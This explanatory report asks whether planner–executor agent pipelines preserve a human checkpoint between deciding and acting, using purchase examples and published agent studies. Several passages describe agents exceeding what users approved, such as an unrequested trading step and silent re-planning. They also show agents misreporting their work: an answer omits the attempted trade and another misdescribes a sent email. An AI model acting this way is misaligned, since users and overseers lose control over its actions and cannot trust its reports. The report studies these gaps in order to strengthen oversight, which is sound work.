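# Do planner–executor and role-specialized agent pipelines restore the boundary between deciding and acting?

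## The four stages of automation and how an agent loop merges them

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and a set of tools, such as a web search, a database query or a purchasing form. The model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, repeating this until it produces a final answer. In the simplest design, a single model does all of this. Other designs split the work between a planner, which writes down the steps, and an executor, which carries them out. Some also have a verifier, which checks their output.

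Separating planning from execution could help human oversight, because a person can read the plan and object before anything happens. That advantage may not last through an actual run. An executor that is itself a language model may depart from the plan, and if the plan changes midway, the person who approved the original may never see the new version. Human factors research, which studies how people work with systems such as aircraft and control rooms, had terms for this problem before language models existed.

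### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wrote *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) to give designers a basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They divide a system's work into four stages that roughly follow how a person handles a task. Information acquisition gathers the raw data. Information analysis turns the data into something usable, such as a comparison or a forecast. Decision selection chooses among the alternatives, and action implementation carries out the choice.

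A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Purchasing software might fetch every price and leave the comparison to a buyer, or it might also compare the prices, choose a supplier and fill in the order form, and leave the buyer only to submit it. Two workflows can write the same email but differ in whether a person keeps control. In an example from *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of automation templates on the platform n8n, a person keeps control when the model stores the email as a draft but not when the model sends it.

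Parasuraman and his co-authors also use a ten-level scale to describe how a person and a computer divide authority over decisions. At level 5 the computer executes its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it executes the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adapts the decision and action stages to AI systems that write, defend and attack software. It keeps a level at which the machine prepares an action and executes it only on approval.

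The model of 2000 is a simplification, as the paper that introduced it acknowledges. Stages of human information processing overlap in time, and people often move through them in cycles of perceiving and acting. The paper keeps the four stages because designers can use them. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human factors researchers, go further and agree with their colleague Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. This is a serious objection to using the model to predict what operators will do, but a much weaker objection to using it to label the parts of a system, which is all that the analysis of agents requires.

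A stage boundary is a point in a run where one stage, such as deciding, has ended and the next, such as acting, has not yet begun. The boundary between deciding and acting is the valuable one for a supervisor, because the decision is finished and readable but nobody has acted on it. Once the action begins, the supervisor can only repair or undo it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that some agent actions are costly or irreversible and that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors. They propose action gating, among other remedies, where the system requires explicit verification before it takes a consequential path.

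But adding boundaries does not always give users more control. Mitchell and her co-authors also describe approval fatigue, in which users who must approve many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. So a useful boundary comes before an important decision and shows the person enough to judge it.

### One purchase in a ReAct loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) noted in *ReAct* that earlier research had mostly treated reasoning and acting by language models as separate topics, and they deliberately combined the two. In a ReAct loop, one model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating these steps until it stops.

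In the formal definition, the agent at step $t$ has a context $c_t$, the record of everything it has observed and done, and a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ that produces the next action. Ordinary actions, such as a search or a click on "buy", come from a set $A$. Yao and colleagues enlarge this set to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An output from $L$, called a thought, changes nothing outside the agent and returns no observation. The agent only appends it to the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. Deciding and acting are then two kinds of output from one policy that reads one context, and the definition does not require deciding to finish before acting begins.

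In this constructed example, an agent has to compare the price of a water filter at two suppliers and order 20 units from the cheaper one. The table shows a possible trajectory (the recorded sequence of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations in one run) and the stage each line belongs to.

| Line | Type | Content | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought | Both prices are needed; look up Supplier A, then Supplier B | Decision selection |
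| 2 | Action | Look up the price at Supplier A | Information acquisition |
| 3 | Observation | €4.10 per unit | Information acquisition |
| 4 | Action | Look up the price at Supplier B | Information acquisition |
| 5 | Observation | €3.80 per unit | Information acquisition |
| 6 | Thought | B is cheaper by €0.30 a unit, so order 20 from B | Information analysis, then decision selection |
| 7 | Action | Order 20 units from Supplier B | Action implementation |
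| 8 | Observation | Order refused: the minimum at B is 25 units | Information acquisition |
| 9 | Thought | 25 units from B cost €95, 20 units from A cost €82, so order from A | Information analysis, then decision selection |
| 10 | Action | Order 20 units from Supplier A | Action implementation |
| 11 | Observation | Order confirmed, total €82 | Information acquisition |

All four stages occur, several of them more than once. The agent chooses Supplier B, tries to act, learns something and chooses Supplier A instead. A buyer who had read and approved the thought in line 6 would have agreed to a purchase that never took place. The actual purchase rests on line 9, where the model weighed five spare filters against €13. The task doesn't specify which to prefer, and another buyer might well have taken the 25 units at the lower unit price. The model made that choice itself, one line before spending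 the money.

The refusal in line 8 is only the most visible of these turns. Each observation goes into the context that produces the next output, so any tool result can prompt a new decision. If the lookup in line 3 had returned "out of stock", the rest of the run would have been different. This influence can also be harmful. In a sample of failed ReAct runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, Yao and colleagues attributed 23% of the failures to searches that returned nothing useful and misdirected the reasoning.

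The table begins with a decision because the agent chooses to acquire information. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, borrow the term epistemic action from cognitive science for actions that improve the basis of a later choice. They distinguish acquiring missing evidence, transforming existing evidence, and probing a system to provoke a revealing response. The two price lookups acquired missing evidence. The refused order accidentally worked as a probe, because it revealed the minimum quantity. If Supplier B had accepted it, the same call would have been a purchase. A rule that lets an agent gather information freely but stops it before it acts therefore has to specify which tool calls count as gathering information and which count as acting, and some calls can turn out to be either.

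ReAct leaves a written record, which Yao and colleagues count among its advantages. A person can read the thoughts to see the apparent basis of an action, and can edit a thought during the run to correct what follows. But the loop continues without waiting for a person to do either. In tasks with many actions, the model also determines when to write a thought, so an order could appear with no line 6 or line 9 before it. Mitchell and colleagues add that traces are long and arrive fast, and that the reasoning an agent writes down does not always reflect what drove its actions.

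The loop also has practical merits. With PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. In WebShop, a simulated store where the agent must buy a product that fits a written request, the success rates were 40.0% and 30.1% (human experts reached 59.6%). Both comparisons test reasoning with action against action alone. Neither tests the loop against a design that plans first, so they don't show how much a firmer boundary would reduce performance, if at all.

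### Plans that change in the open and plans that change silently

A planner–executor version of the purchase would begin with a plan to get the price at Supplier A, get the price at Supplier B, and order 20 units from the cheaper one. Some planners write the whole plan before receiving any observations. The executor may be plain code that makes the calls in order, or another language model that reads each step and works out how to do it. A verifier could check the plan for a missing step, the order form for the right quantity, or the confirmation for the right total.

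Now Supplier B refuses the order of 20 units. In open re-planning, the system issues and records a revised plan when it changes course. The executor reports the refusal, and the planner replaces the final step with "order 20 units from Supplier A". In silent re-planning, the executor changes course without a revised plan. It orders 20 units from Supplier A, or 25 from Supplier B, while the final step on file is still "order 20 units from the cheaper".

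The purchase may be the same in both cases, and the silent executor may have chosen well, but a reader of the plan comes to believe something different in each case. That matters because people do rely on plans. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, found that developers put more effort into planning to reduce the supervision they would need later. One of them called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a riskier habit. When reviewing finished work, some developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and judged the output by how good the plan seemed. The study attributes this to five named participants, so it is weak evidence of how common the habit is. The shortcut is understandable, since a plan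 is much shorter than the code it describes, but it is reliable only to the extent that the executor follows the plan. Researchers have measured programming agents departing from the plans in their instructions.

More components can also make a run harder to follow. Mitchell and her co-authors warn that interactions among planners, executors and evaluators can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output, and that in practice it can be impossible to answer even a simple question, such as why an agent modified a plan. Someone supervising a pipeline with three roles may have to reconcile three partial records.

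Adding a verifier does not settle the matter either, for a reason that Ghanem puts in mathematical form. His case is software in which one model writes code and another checks it. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the builder makes a given kind of error on task $x$, and $t(x)$ the probability that the verifier misses that error when it is there. If the two fail independently on any given task, the share of tasks on which an error slips past both is

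$$P_{\text{esc}} = E[b]\,E[t] + \text{Cov}(b,t).$$

Multiplying the two average rates gives only the first term. The covariance is positive when the tasks that are hard for the builder are also hard for the verifier. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The builder errs on 2% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, and the verifier misses 10% of the errors on easy tasks and 70% of those on hard ones. The average rates are 16% and 40%, which multiply to 6.4%, but 10.6% of tasks end with an undetected error.

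Ghanem argues that a shared model family or shared training data makes this overlap worse, because a model tends to accept the patterns that a similar model tends to produce. He also hypothesizes that AI builders, defenders and testers from one source fail together, but notes that nobody has yet measured this across all three roles. The same arithmetic applies to a planner and a verifier built on the same model. A deterministic check, such as code that compares the order quantity with the number 20, avoids this problem for the one kind of error it covers.

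### Four tests for a stage boundary

Component names are weak evidence of whether a boundary exists between deciding and acting. Four tests check for it directly. They are original to this report but draw on the works above.

1. Order: is the decision complete before the action it governs? In the ReAct trajectory each order follows a thought that justifies it, yet the choice of supplier stays open until the second order goes out. The three-step plan does somewhat better, because it fixes the rule for choosing in advance. It does not name a supplier, and the executor has to fill that in.

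2. Authority: can the executor do what the plan does not contain? An executor with free use of the ordering form can buy 25 units when the plan says 20. An executor cannot do so if the control flow, meaning the rules in code that determine which step runs next, admits only the calls and values in the plan.

3. Disclosure: does a change of course produce a revised plan? A remark somewhere in the trajectory, like the thought about €95 and €82, does not pass this test. It explains the change to someone who is already reading that line, and it leaves the plan on file as it was.

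4. Checkpoint: can a person stop the run at the boundary with enough information to judge, and does a changed plan return to that person? A human checkpoint is a point at which the run waits for a person to approve, change or stop it. Approval of "order 20 units from the cheaper" before anyone knows the prices is a thin sort of approval. If the buyer approves an order from Supplier B and the system then buys from Supplier A without asking again, the checkpoint covered a decision that no longer governs the purchase.

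A design can pass some of these tests and fail others. Plain code that follows a fixed list does well on the authority test but may still run from start to finish without a checkpoint. A system can also publish every revision of its plan without giving anyone time to read them.

The tests also call for different kinds of evidence. Reading the source code can often settle the question of authority, if the limits are set in code or tool permissions rather than in an instruction that a model may ignore. When the executor is a language model, testing order and disclosure requires trajectories, because only the record of a run shows whether the model skipped or added a step. *From Plan to Action* (2026) compares the phases in each trajectory of a programming agent with those in the plan the agent was told to follow. For the checkpoint, inspecting the software can establish that there is a pause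 and what appears on the screen, but user studies are needed to learn whether people notice a bad plan during that pause.

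## Plans written as tool calls in ReWOO and LLMCompiler

If a plan is written in ordinary sentences, something must still decide which tools to call. A planner can avoid this by writing each step as a tool call, with the tool's name and inputs, so that plain code can run the list. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent built this way, and *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) followed with LLMCompiler. Both teams wanted to use fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and Kim and colleagues also wanted faster answers. Neither team was aiming for oversight, but both designs clearly separate the model that writes the calls from the code that makes them.

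### A plan with blanks in it

ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", has three components. The Planner, a language model, receives the task and a list of tools and writes all the steps before any tool runs. Each step has a one-sentence description and a tool call. The Planner gives each call's result a placeholder name (#E1, #E2 and so on), which later steps can use in their inputs before the result is known. The Workers, which are the tools themselves, then run and fill in the placeholders with their results. Finally, the Solver, another call to a language model, reads the task, the plan and all the results and writes the answer.

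One published example is the question of who made the 1989 comic book whose film version featured the actor Jon Polito. The plan is to search Wikipedia for Polito (#E1), ask a language model to name the comic book given #E1 (#E2), search Wikipedia for "#E2 film version" (#E3), and ask a language model who made #E2 given #E3. The Planner wrote the third step without knowing that #E2 would turn out to be *The Rocketeer*. Xu and colleagues use the term "foreseeable reasoning" for this need to anticipate what kind of result each call will return. The model can guess wrong, and some failed plans called for looking a person up on Wikipedia and then extracting an age that the article did not contain.

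The purchase of 20 water filters from the cheaper of two suppliers looks like this in ReWOO's notation, with invented tools for the price lookup and the order:

```
Plan: Find the unit price at Supplier A.
#E1 = Price[Supplier A; water filter]

Plan: Find the unit price at Supplier B.
#E2 = Price[Supplier B; water filter]

Plan: Choose the cheaper supplier and write the order.
#E3 = LLM[Write an order for 20 filters from the cheaper
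      supplier. Price at A: #E1. Price at B: #E2]

Plan: Place the order.
#E4 = Order[#E3]
```

A buyer who approves this plan knows that the system will make two lookups and place one order, and knows the rule for choosing, but doesn't know the supplier, the price or the total. The quantity isn't fixed either, because a language model writes #E3 and the number 20 appears only in its instructions. If the model writes 200, the code submits an order for 200, unless the order tool has its own limit. A more careful plan would end in `Order[#E3; 20 units]`, with only the supplier's name in #E3. A person can approve more of an action when the Planner writes more of its input as constants.

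With the prices from the earlier example, #E3 becomes an order for 20 units from Supplier B, which refuses it because its minimum is 25. The plan has no further steps, so the Solver can only report the refusal. The ReAct agent went on to buy from Supplier A on its own judgement. ReWOO's fixed plan prevents a purchase that nobody approved, but the buyer doesn't get the filters.

Xu and colleagues published plans with the same kind of blank. In one, a user asked the system to email the computer scientist Yann LeCun about a teaching job. The plan took the recipient from a Google search, so the email step began with the placeholder #E3. The search returned three fragments, "@lecun.org", "@fb.com" and "@courant.nyu.edu", which went into the address field, and the tool reported "email sent". Another user asked only whether there was a stock to recommend that day. The Planner added a step that connects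 to a trading program and takes the recommendation, not yet generated, as its input. The trading tool returned "No evidence found", and the final answer recommended a stock without mentioning the attempted trade. Someone reading this plan before it ran could have noticed the trading step, but ReWOO starts the Workers without waiting for anyone to read the plan.

### Analysis that comes after the action

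ReWOO goes through the four stages of the human factors model in a different order, starting with a decision. The Planner chooses what to look up and what to do with the results before it has observed anything. The Workers then acquire information and act in the order the plan sets. Some analysis can take place along the way, as in #E3 above, but only the Solver receives all the evidence together, and it runs last. In the supplier plan, it reads the two prices after the order has been placed.

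Xu and colleagues rely on the Solver to catch mistakes. They instruct it to use the plan and the evidence "with caution", report that this improves results, and credit the Solver with making up for some failures of the Planner or a Worker. One of their questions is whether it is plausible that Jorge Soler "entered the attacking zone", a phrase from ice hockey. The search returned only a page of baseball statistics, and the Solver correctly concluded that the statement was implausible. This check is useful when the task is to answer a question, but it comes too late when a tool call has placed an order or sent an email, since the Solver can only describe what has already happened.

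Its description may not even be accurate. After the system had emailed LeCun, the Solver's answer showed an email with a different subject line and text, including a date four days before the one the clock tool had returned. A user who read only that answer would have been wrong about what the system had sent.

Xu and colleagues also tested total tool failure on HotpotQA by making every tool return "No evidence found". ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero and ReWOO's from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReWOO's remaining correct answers presumably came from what the model had learned in training. Xu and colleagues count this result as robustness, which is fair for token use, since ReWOO used slightly fewer tokens than usual while ReAct used more. But running a plan to its end whatever the tools return is less reassuring when the last step spends money. If both price lookups came back empty, the model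 behind #E3 would still be told to write an order, and the code would still submit whatever it wrote.

A poor tool result can't disrupt a plan that was fixed in advance, but it also can't prompt a change of plan. The ReWOO paper's comparison of 100 failed runs from each system is consistent with this. It found bad reasoning in 76 of the ReAct runs and 51 of the ReWOO runs, and ReAct ran out of context space in 18 runs while ReWOO never did. However, useless tool results contributed to more ReWOO failures (29, against 20 for ReAct), and ReWOO more often drew a wrong answer from sound evidence (11 runs, against 3).

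Advance planning does not work for some tasks. Xu and colleagues give the example of a simulated room with dozens of drawers, shelves and cabinets, where the task is to put a vase in a safe. The Planner has no information about where the vase is, so its plan would have to include searching every possible place.

### LLMCompiler and its graph of tasks

Kim and colleagues illustrate LLMCompiler with the question of how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. Its planner, the Function Calling Planner, writes three tasks. Tasks 1 and 2 search for Microsoft's and Apple's values, and task 3 is a calculation whose input contains the placeholders $1 and $2 for the search results. The placeholders show that task 3 must wait for both searches, which do not have to wait for each other. The tasks form a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from each task to those that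 need its result and never form a loop.

The Task Fetching Unit, a simple queue written in ordinary code with no language model, works through this graph. Once all of a task's inputs are ready, it replaces the placeholders with the real values and sends the task to the Executor, which can run several tasks at once. In the example, both searches start together, and the calculation starts when both have finished.

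Each plan ends with a built-in function called finish. At that point a language model reads the results and either writes the answer or calls for a new plan. If a new plan is needed, the results go back to the Planner, and the cycle repeats until there is an answer. Kim and colleagues needed this loop for the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In each round the system proposes partial calculations, scores them and keeps the best. The next plan starts from those calculations, which the Planner could not have known in advance.

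Open re-planning could also complete the purchase. After Supplier B's refusal, the Planner could issue a revised plan to order from Supplier A. The buyer would be better off approving this plan than the original, since it names the supplier and shows what the filters will cost. A designer could do this deliberately by limiting the first plan to lookups, putting the order in the second with real values in place of the blanks, and asking for approval of the second. Kim and colleagues do not propose this, but their loop would allow it.

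LLMCompiler's plans are harder to read than ReWOO's. Xu and colleagues ask ReWOO's Planner to describe each step "with rich details", while Kim and colleagues tell LLMCompiler's planner never to explain the plan with comments. This saves tokens but leaves a supervisor with only a list of calls.

### Tasks that start before the plan is complete

In the design described so far, the Planner finishes before any task runs. To save time, Kim and colleagues add a streamed planner, which sends each task to the Task Fetching Unit as soon as it has written it. The task starts once its inputs are available, even if the Planner is still writing the rest. The idea comes from processors, which begin one instruction before finishing the previous one.

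They model the time saved for a plan of $N$ independent tasks. Let $T_P(P_i)$ be the time it takes to write task $i$ and $T_E(E_i)$ the time it takes to run it. If the Planner has to finish first, the total is all the writing plus the slowest task:

$$T^{C} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T_P(P_i) + \max_{k} T_E(E_k).$$

With streaming, the earlier tasks run while the Planner writes. If they are done by the time the last one finishes, only the last one adds to the total:

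$$T^{SC} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T_P(P_i) + T_E(E_N).$$

Streaming saved more time when the tools were slower. It reduced the average time from 4.00 to 3.95 seconds on HotpotQA and from 5.64 to 5.47 seconds on a set of film recommendation questions. On ParallelQA, a set of 113 questions that Kim and colleagues built to require both searches and arithmetic, the average fell from 21.72 to 16.69 seconds, a 1.3-times speedup, because the Planner could write further tasks while the slow arithmetic tool ran.

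A supervisor therefore has no complete plan to review before execution begins. Suppose the buyer also wants to cancel a standing order with an old supplier, and the Planner writes the cancellation first, followed by the two lookups, the choice and the new order. The cancellation needs no result from any other task, so it starts at once. By the time the plan is complete, the old order is gone, and nobody knows yet whether the new one will go through. The buyer would surely prefer to cancel last, but LLMCompiler marks a dependency only where one task uses another's output, and the cancellation doesn't use the output of the new order. Kim and colleagues also instruct the Planner to make as many tasks as possible run in parallel, which further favors starting the cancellation early.

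Each call is still fully specified before it runs. In that sense the stage boundary still exists, but only at the level of a single call, as in a ReAct loop. A ReAct agent, however, sees the previous result before it commits to the next call.

None of this did any harm in the experiments, where the tools searched, calculated or opened product pages. Streaming is also optional. According to the measurements, turning it off adds between 0.05 and five seconds per question. A person takes longer than that to read a plan, so a system that waits for approval gains little from streaming.

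Later work on starting calls early is more careful about side effects. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) covers systems that start a step by guessing its input. It rules out early starts for actions such as sending an email or charging a card, unless the system can hold the effect back or safely repeat it. *TomasuLLM* (2026) runs calls early in private copies and commits them in their original order, so the system can discard early work. LLMCompiler's streaming does not guess inputs, but it would also make sense there to start lookups early and delay cancellations.

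### Decisions inside a tool

Plain code runs the plan in both systems, but the tools it calls can themselves be language models. ReWOO's tools include a general-purpose model, which wrote #E3 in the supplier plan, and a calculator that also relies on a model. LLMCompiler even accepts complete agents as tools. One of its examples compares the sales forecasts in Apple's and Microsoft's latest annual filings, with a separate "analyzer agent" reading each filing. The plan has one line per company and does not show what the agent decides while working on the filing.

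Kim and colleagues traced 36 wrong answers on ParallelQA to their causes. The Planner was at fault in 8%, the Executor in 64% and the final answering step in 28%. In a typical Executor failure, the arithmetic tool, which uses a language model to interpret its input, picked the wrong figure or mishandled a unit conversion. So in about nine out of ten failures, a person who had checked the plan beforehand would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

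### What the plans saved in 2023

Both teams compared their systems with ReAct, on OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

| System and test | Model | Accuracy or success, ReAct | Accuracy or success, planned | Cost or time, ReAct → planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWOO, HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.8% | 42.4% | 9,795 → 1,986 tokens per question |
| LLMCompiler, HotpotQA comparison questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.5% | 62.0% | 7.1 → 4.0 s; $5.00 → $1.47 per 1,000 questions |
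| LLMCompiler, film recommendation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.5% | 77.1% | 20.5 → 5.5 s; $20.46 → $3.04 per 1,000 |
| LLMCompiler, ParallelQA | GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1% | 89.4% | 35.9 → 16.7 s; $480 → $103 per 1,000 |
| LLMCompiler, WebShop | GPT-4 | 35.2% | 55.6% | 19.9 → 26.7 s |

ReWOO beat ReAct in accuracy on HotpotQA by only 16 questions in 1,000, and ReAct scored higher on the stricter measure of exact match, 32.2% to 30.4%. ReWOO's token savings are a more solid result, and they follow from its design. In a ReAct loop, the model rereads the whole record before every step. If a run has $k$ steps and each adds $s$ tokens to the record, this rereading totals $s\,k(k-1)/2$ tokens. ReWOO's Solver reads the record once, which takes $sk$ tokens. For ten steps of 200 tokens, that is 9,000 tokens for ReAct and 2,000 for ReWOO, and ReAct also resends its instructions and examples at every step.

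Some of LLMCompiler's gain came from using code to run the planned tool calls, which made early stopping less likely. The film recommendation task requires eight searches. In its original form, ReAct stopped early in about 85% of cases, while LLMCompiler completed all eight searches in 99%. A prompt that discouraged early stopping helped ReAct, but it still did worse than LLMCompiler. In under 3% of the HotpotQA questions, however, ReAct did better than LLMCompiler because it made one extra search under a different name after a failed one.

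LLMCompiler bought something in only one test, the simulated store WebShop. It was slower there than ReAct, which Kim and colleagues attribute mainly to the time the Planner needs. But it was much more successful, because it opened all the products a search returned before choosing, while ReAct tended to settle on an item with too little information. LLMCompiler's plan could contain only two tools, one that searches and one that opens product pages. The model chose the item to buy afterwards, from what these had gathered, so someone who approved the plan would have approved the browsing but had no say in the purchase.

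### What later work kept

The advantage in accuracy has not held up well. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tested adapted versions of both designs against a plain tool-calling agent, all on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. ReWOO, with re-planning added, scored within 2.7 points of the plain agent, while LLMCompiler scored 7.2 to 16.7 points below it on three of four benchmarks. They concede that another adaptation of LLMCompiler might do better, and they did not measure speed, which LLMCompiler was designed to improve. Still, their results make it hard to argue that writing a plan in advance improves accuracy by itself.

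Results in *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that fixed plans are held back by the inability to look for further tools during the run. On ToolBench, a collection of tasks over thousands of tools, ReWOO with GPT-4.1 succeeded in 37.0% of tasks within two attempts. ReAct with the same model reached 34.1% when it was also limited to tools selected at the start, and 53.0% when it could search for more during the run. Planning first did not lower the success rate in that comparison. The paper's own system therefore alternates between searching for tools and using them, and writes a new plan for each phase. It also treats one call as dependent on another if it needs a change that the other makes, even when no output passes between them. In the example of the standing order, that would let a planner put the cancellation last.

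Placeholders and task graphs have become common. *OrchDAG* (2025) uses inputs such as $2.outputkey1, which refers to one named field of an earlier result. In *BatchDAG* (2026), a planner writes the whole graph for a data analysis, some of whose steps are language-model calls, and the software runs it in waves. *KAIJU* (2026) again found that planning is slower than ReAct on easy tasks (3.9 seconds against 3.6) and faster on complex ones, and *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) interprets LLMCompiler's mixed results the same way.

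Filling the blanks correctly remains difficult. In Shrestha and colleagues' system, the model may not write input values itself. It has to point to a source for each one, such as a phrase from the user or a field in an earlier result, and code copies or converts the value. This would have stopped a model from turning 20 units into 200. But the system checks whether a value belongs to the right person or product after the call, and they note that this check cannot undo an action with the wrong target.

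Others use fixed plans to defend against instructions hidden in tool results. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to such designs, executors range from a simple loop over the steps to a full ReAct agent that receives one step as its goal. Readers can therefore infer little from the name "plan-then-execute" about how much the executor still decides.

### The four tests applied

ReWOO formally meets the requirement that deciding come before acting, because its plan contains every call before the first tool runs. The plan settles which tools will run and how their results feed into one another, but details such as the supplier or the recipient of the email are settled later. LLMCompiler meets the requirement equally well with streaming off. With streaming on, tools can start running before the plan is complete, so the plan as a whole does not meet it.

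Both designs are strongest in limiting the executor's authority. The code that runs the plan cannot add a call, skip one or try another supplier, and preventing this requires no instruction to a model. But a placeholder lets a tool result, or a model's reading of it, determine the content of an action, and an agent used as a tool can do whatever its own tools permit.

ReWOO never changes course, so the question of disclosing a change hardly arises. Its record contains the plan and every result, though as the LeCun email shows, reading the final answer is no substitute for reading them. LLMCompiler discloses changes of course at the level of the task graph, because each one produces a new set of tasks. An agent inside one of those tasks can still silently re-plan by changing its approach without any revision to the graph.

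Neither design has a human checkpoint. In ReWOO, the obvious place for one is between the Planner and the first Worker, where a person would see the complete plan with its blanks still empty. LLMCompiler without streaming could have a checkpoint there too, and another before each new plan runs, when earlier results have filled some of the blanks. As built, LLMCompiler sends each new plan straight to the Task Fetching Unit, so the order to Supplier A would go out without further review by the buyer.

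## Language-model executors in LangChain's plan-and-execute agent and Plan-and-Act

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, released a planner–executor agent in May 2023. Its planner writes ordinary sentences, so plain code cannot run the plan the way it does in ReWOO and LLMCompiler.

LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023) introduced an agent in which a planner writes a list of steps before any tool runs, and code passes the steps one at a time to an executor. The executor, a ReAct loop that LangChain calls an "Action Agent", takes each step as its goal and decides which tools to use. LangChain hoped that giving each model only one job would make both more reliable, and that smaller, cheaper models could eventually do the executing. LangChain had no benchmark results yet, and on its documentation page *Plan and execute* it advised developers not to use the agent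 in production.

### Decisions inside a single step

Suppose the plan for buying water filters contains the step "find the supplier's current price". ReWOO's Planner would have written a call such as `Price[Supplier A; water filter]`, which fixes the tool and its input. LangChain's executor gets only the sentence, and it still has to decide:

- where to look (the supplier's website, a search engine, an old invoice);
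- which filter to price, if the supplier sells several sizes;
- which figure counts as the price, since a page may show prices per unit and per pack, with and without tax;
- what to do if the page shows no price, which could mean giving up, estimating, or filling in a form to request a quote;
- when to stop looking.

The executor can carry out every step of the plan and still buy from the wrong supplier. If it compares Supplier B's price for a pack of two, €7.60, with Supplier A's price for a single filter, €4.10, it will order from A, although B charges only €3.80 per filter. The request for a quote sends the buyer's details to a company, although the step sounds like gathering information. The example code in LangChain's documentation gives the executor one set of tools for the whole run. If that set included an order form, the executor could submit an order during a step meant for looking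 up a price.

The 2023 agent writes its plan before starting on it, which separates deciding from acting, but each step then runs a ReAct loop that mixes them again. The agent also never revisits its plan, so when a supplier refuses an order, the executor can only fail or improvise, which amounts to unannounced re-planning. A later version, described in LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024), calls a language model again after execution to write either the final answer or a follow-up plan.

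### How Plan-and-Act divides a web task

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025), which shares five authors with LLMCompiler, applies this division to web browsing. The Planner receives the user's request and the HTML of the starting page, and writes a numbered list of steps with a reason for each. It is told to describe what to accomplish and leave the clicking and typing to the Executor. For a shipping report covering certain dates, the Planner wrote five steps, which the Executor turned into seven actions: it clicked twice to open the report form, typed two dates, clicked "Show Report", scrolled, and wrote a closing message.

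Plan-and-Act's Executor sees the request, the whole plan, its own previous actions and the current page, and has to work out from these how far along the plan it is and what to do next. In LangChain's 2023 agent, code gives the executor the steps in order, so it cannot skip to a later one. Plan-and-Act has no such code, so its Executor can skip a step, repeat one or end the run early. Since it also knows the user's request, it can pursue the goal without the plan. Erdogan and colleagues intended some of this freedom, and describe the plan as a road map that allows "some flexibility".

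Plan-and-Act's Planner and Executor both needed training. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, completed 9.85% of the test tasks on its own and 14.21% with an untrained Planner. To produce more training data, Plan-and-Act used a language model to write new requests based on existing ones. A web agent attempted them, and a scoring model selected the successful trajectories, which gave 923 examples. GPT-4o then derived plans from the trajectories, assigning each action to a step. It also wrote 10,000 more pairs of requests and plans in the same style, and another 5,000 for the kinds of task the system had failed.

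Plans reconstructed from successful trajectories match the actions in those trajectories by design. The Planner learns from them what a workable plan looks like, but they include no examples of an executor departing from its plan.

### One request, four plans

The full system re-plans after every action. The Planner receives the current page, the list of actions so far and all its earlier plans, but not the text of earlier pages, so anything it will need from those pages has to be in a plan. Each time, the Planner writes only the remaining steps, dropping any that no longer apply and adding details that are now available.

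In one published example, the user asks for the number of successful orders in each month of 2022, and the agent starts on an online shop's administration page.

| Plan | Next step in the plan | Counts noted in the plan | What the Executor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Open the orders report, set the dates and monthly view, generate the report, then analyse it and answer | None | Six actions that produced the report |
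| Second | Extract the counts from the visible rows | January to April | Scrolled down |
| Third | Scroll down and extract the next set | May to October | Scrolled down |
| Fourth | Scroll once more for any remaining counts | November (11) and December (10) | Ended the run and reported all twelve months, with 5 for November |

The first plan could only include the step "analyze the report results", because nobody had seen the report yet. Under a fixed plan, the Executor would have had to do all the analysis in that step. With re-planning, the Planner reads the figures and records them, which makes the work easier to check.

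In the last row, the plan called for another scroll, but the Executor stopped instead. Stopping was harmless because the plans already held all twelve counts, but the Executor also reported 5 orders for November where the plan had 11. Erdogan and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy, which may be a copying error in the paper. If the run went as printed, the plan and the answer disagree, and no later plan could record the disagreement because the system does not re-plan after the final action.

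In another example, a revision changes the question. A user asks how long it takes to walk from the Carnegie Museum of Art to "a library at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). The first plan is to find the university's libraries, pick one and get directions. When the search returns nothing, the Planner writes a new plan to look for libraries *near* CMU, get directions to each and report the closest, which could be a city library unconnected to the university. The change is visible in the revised plan, but a person who had read only the first plan wouldn't know that the answer was now about libraries near the university instead of the university's own.

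### What re-planning added to the scores

The main test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. The table shows Llama 3.3 70B's success rate as the Executor before and after training on the benchmark's own examples and the 923 synthetic trajectories.

| Planner | Untrained Executor | Trained Executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 36.97% |
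| Untrained | 14.21% | 23.63% |
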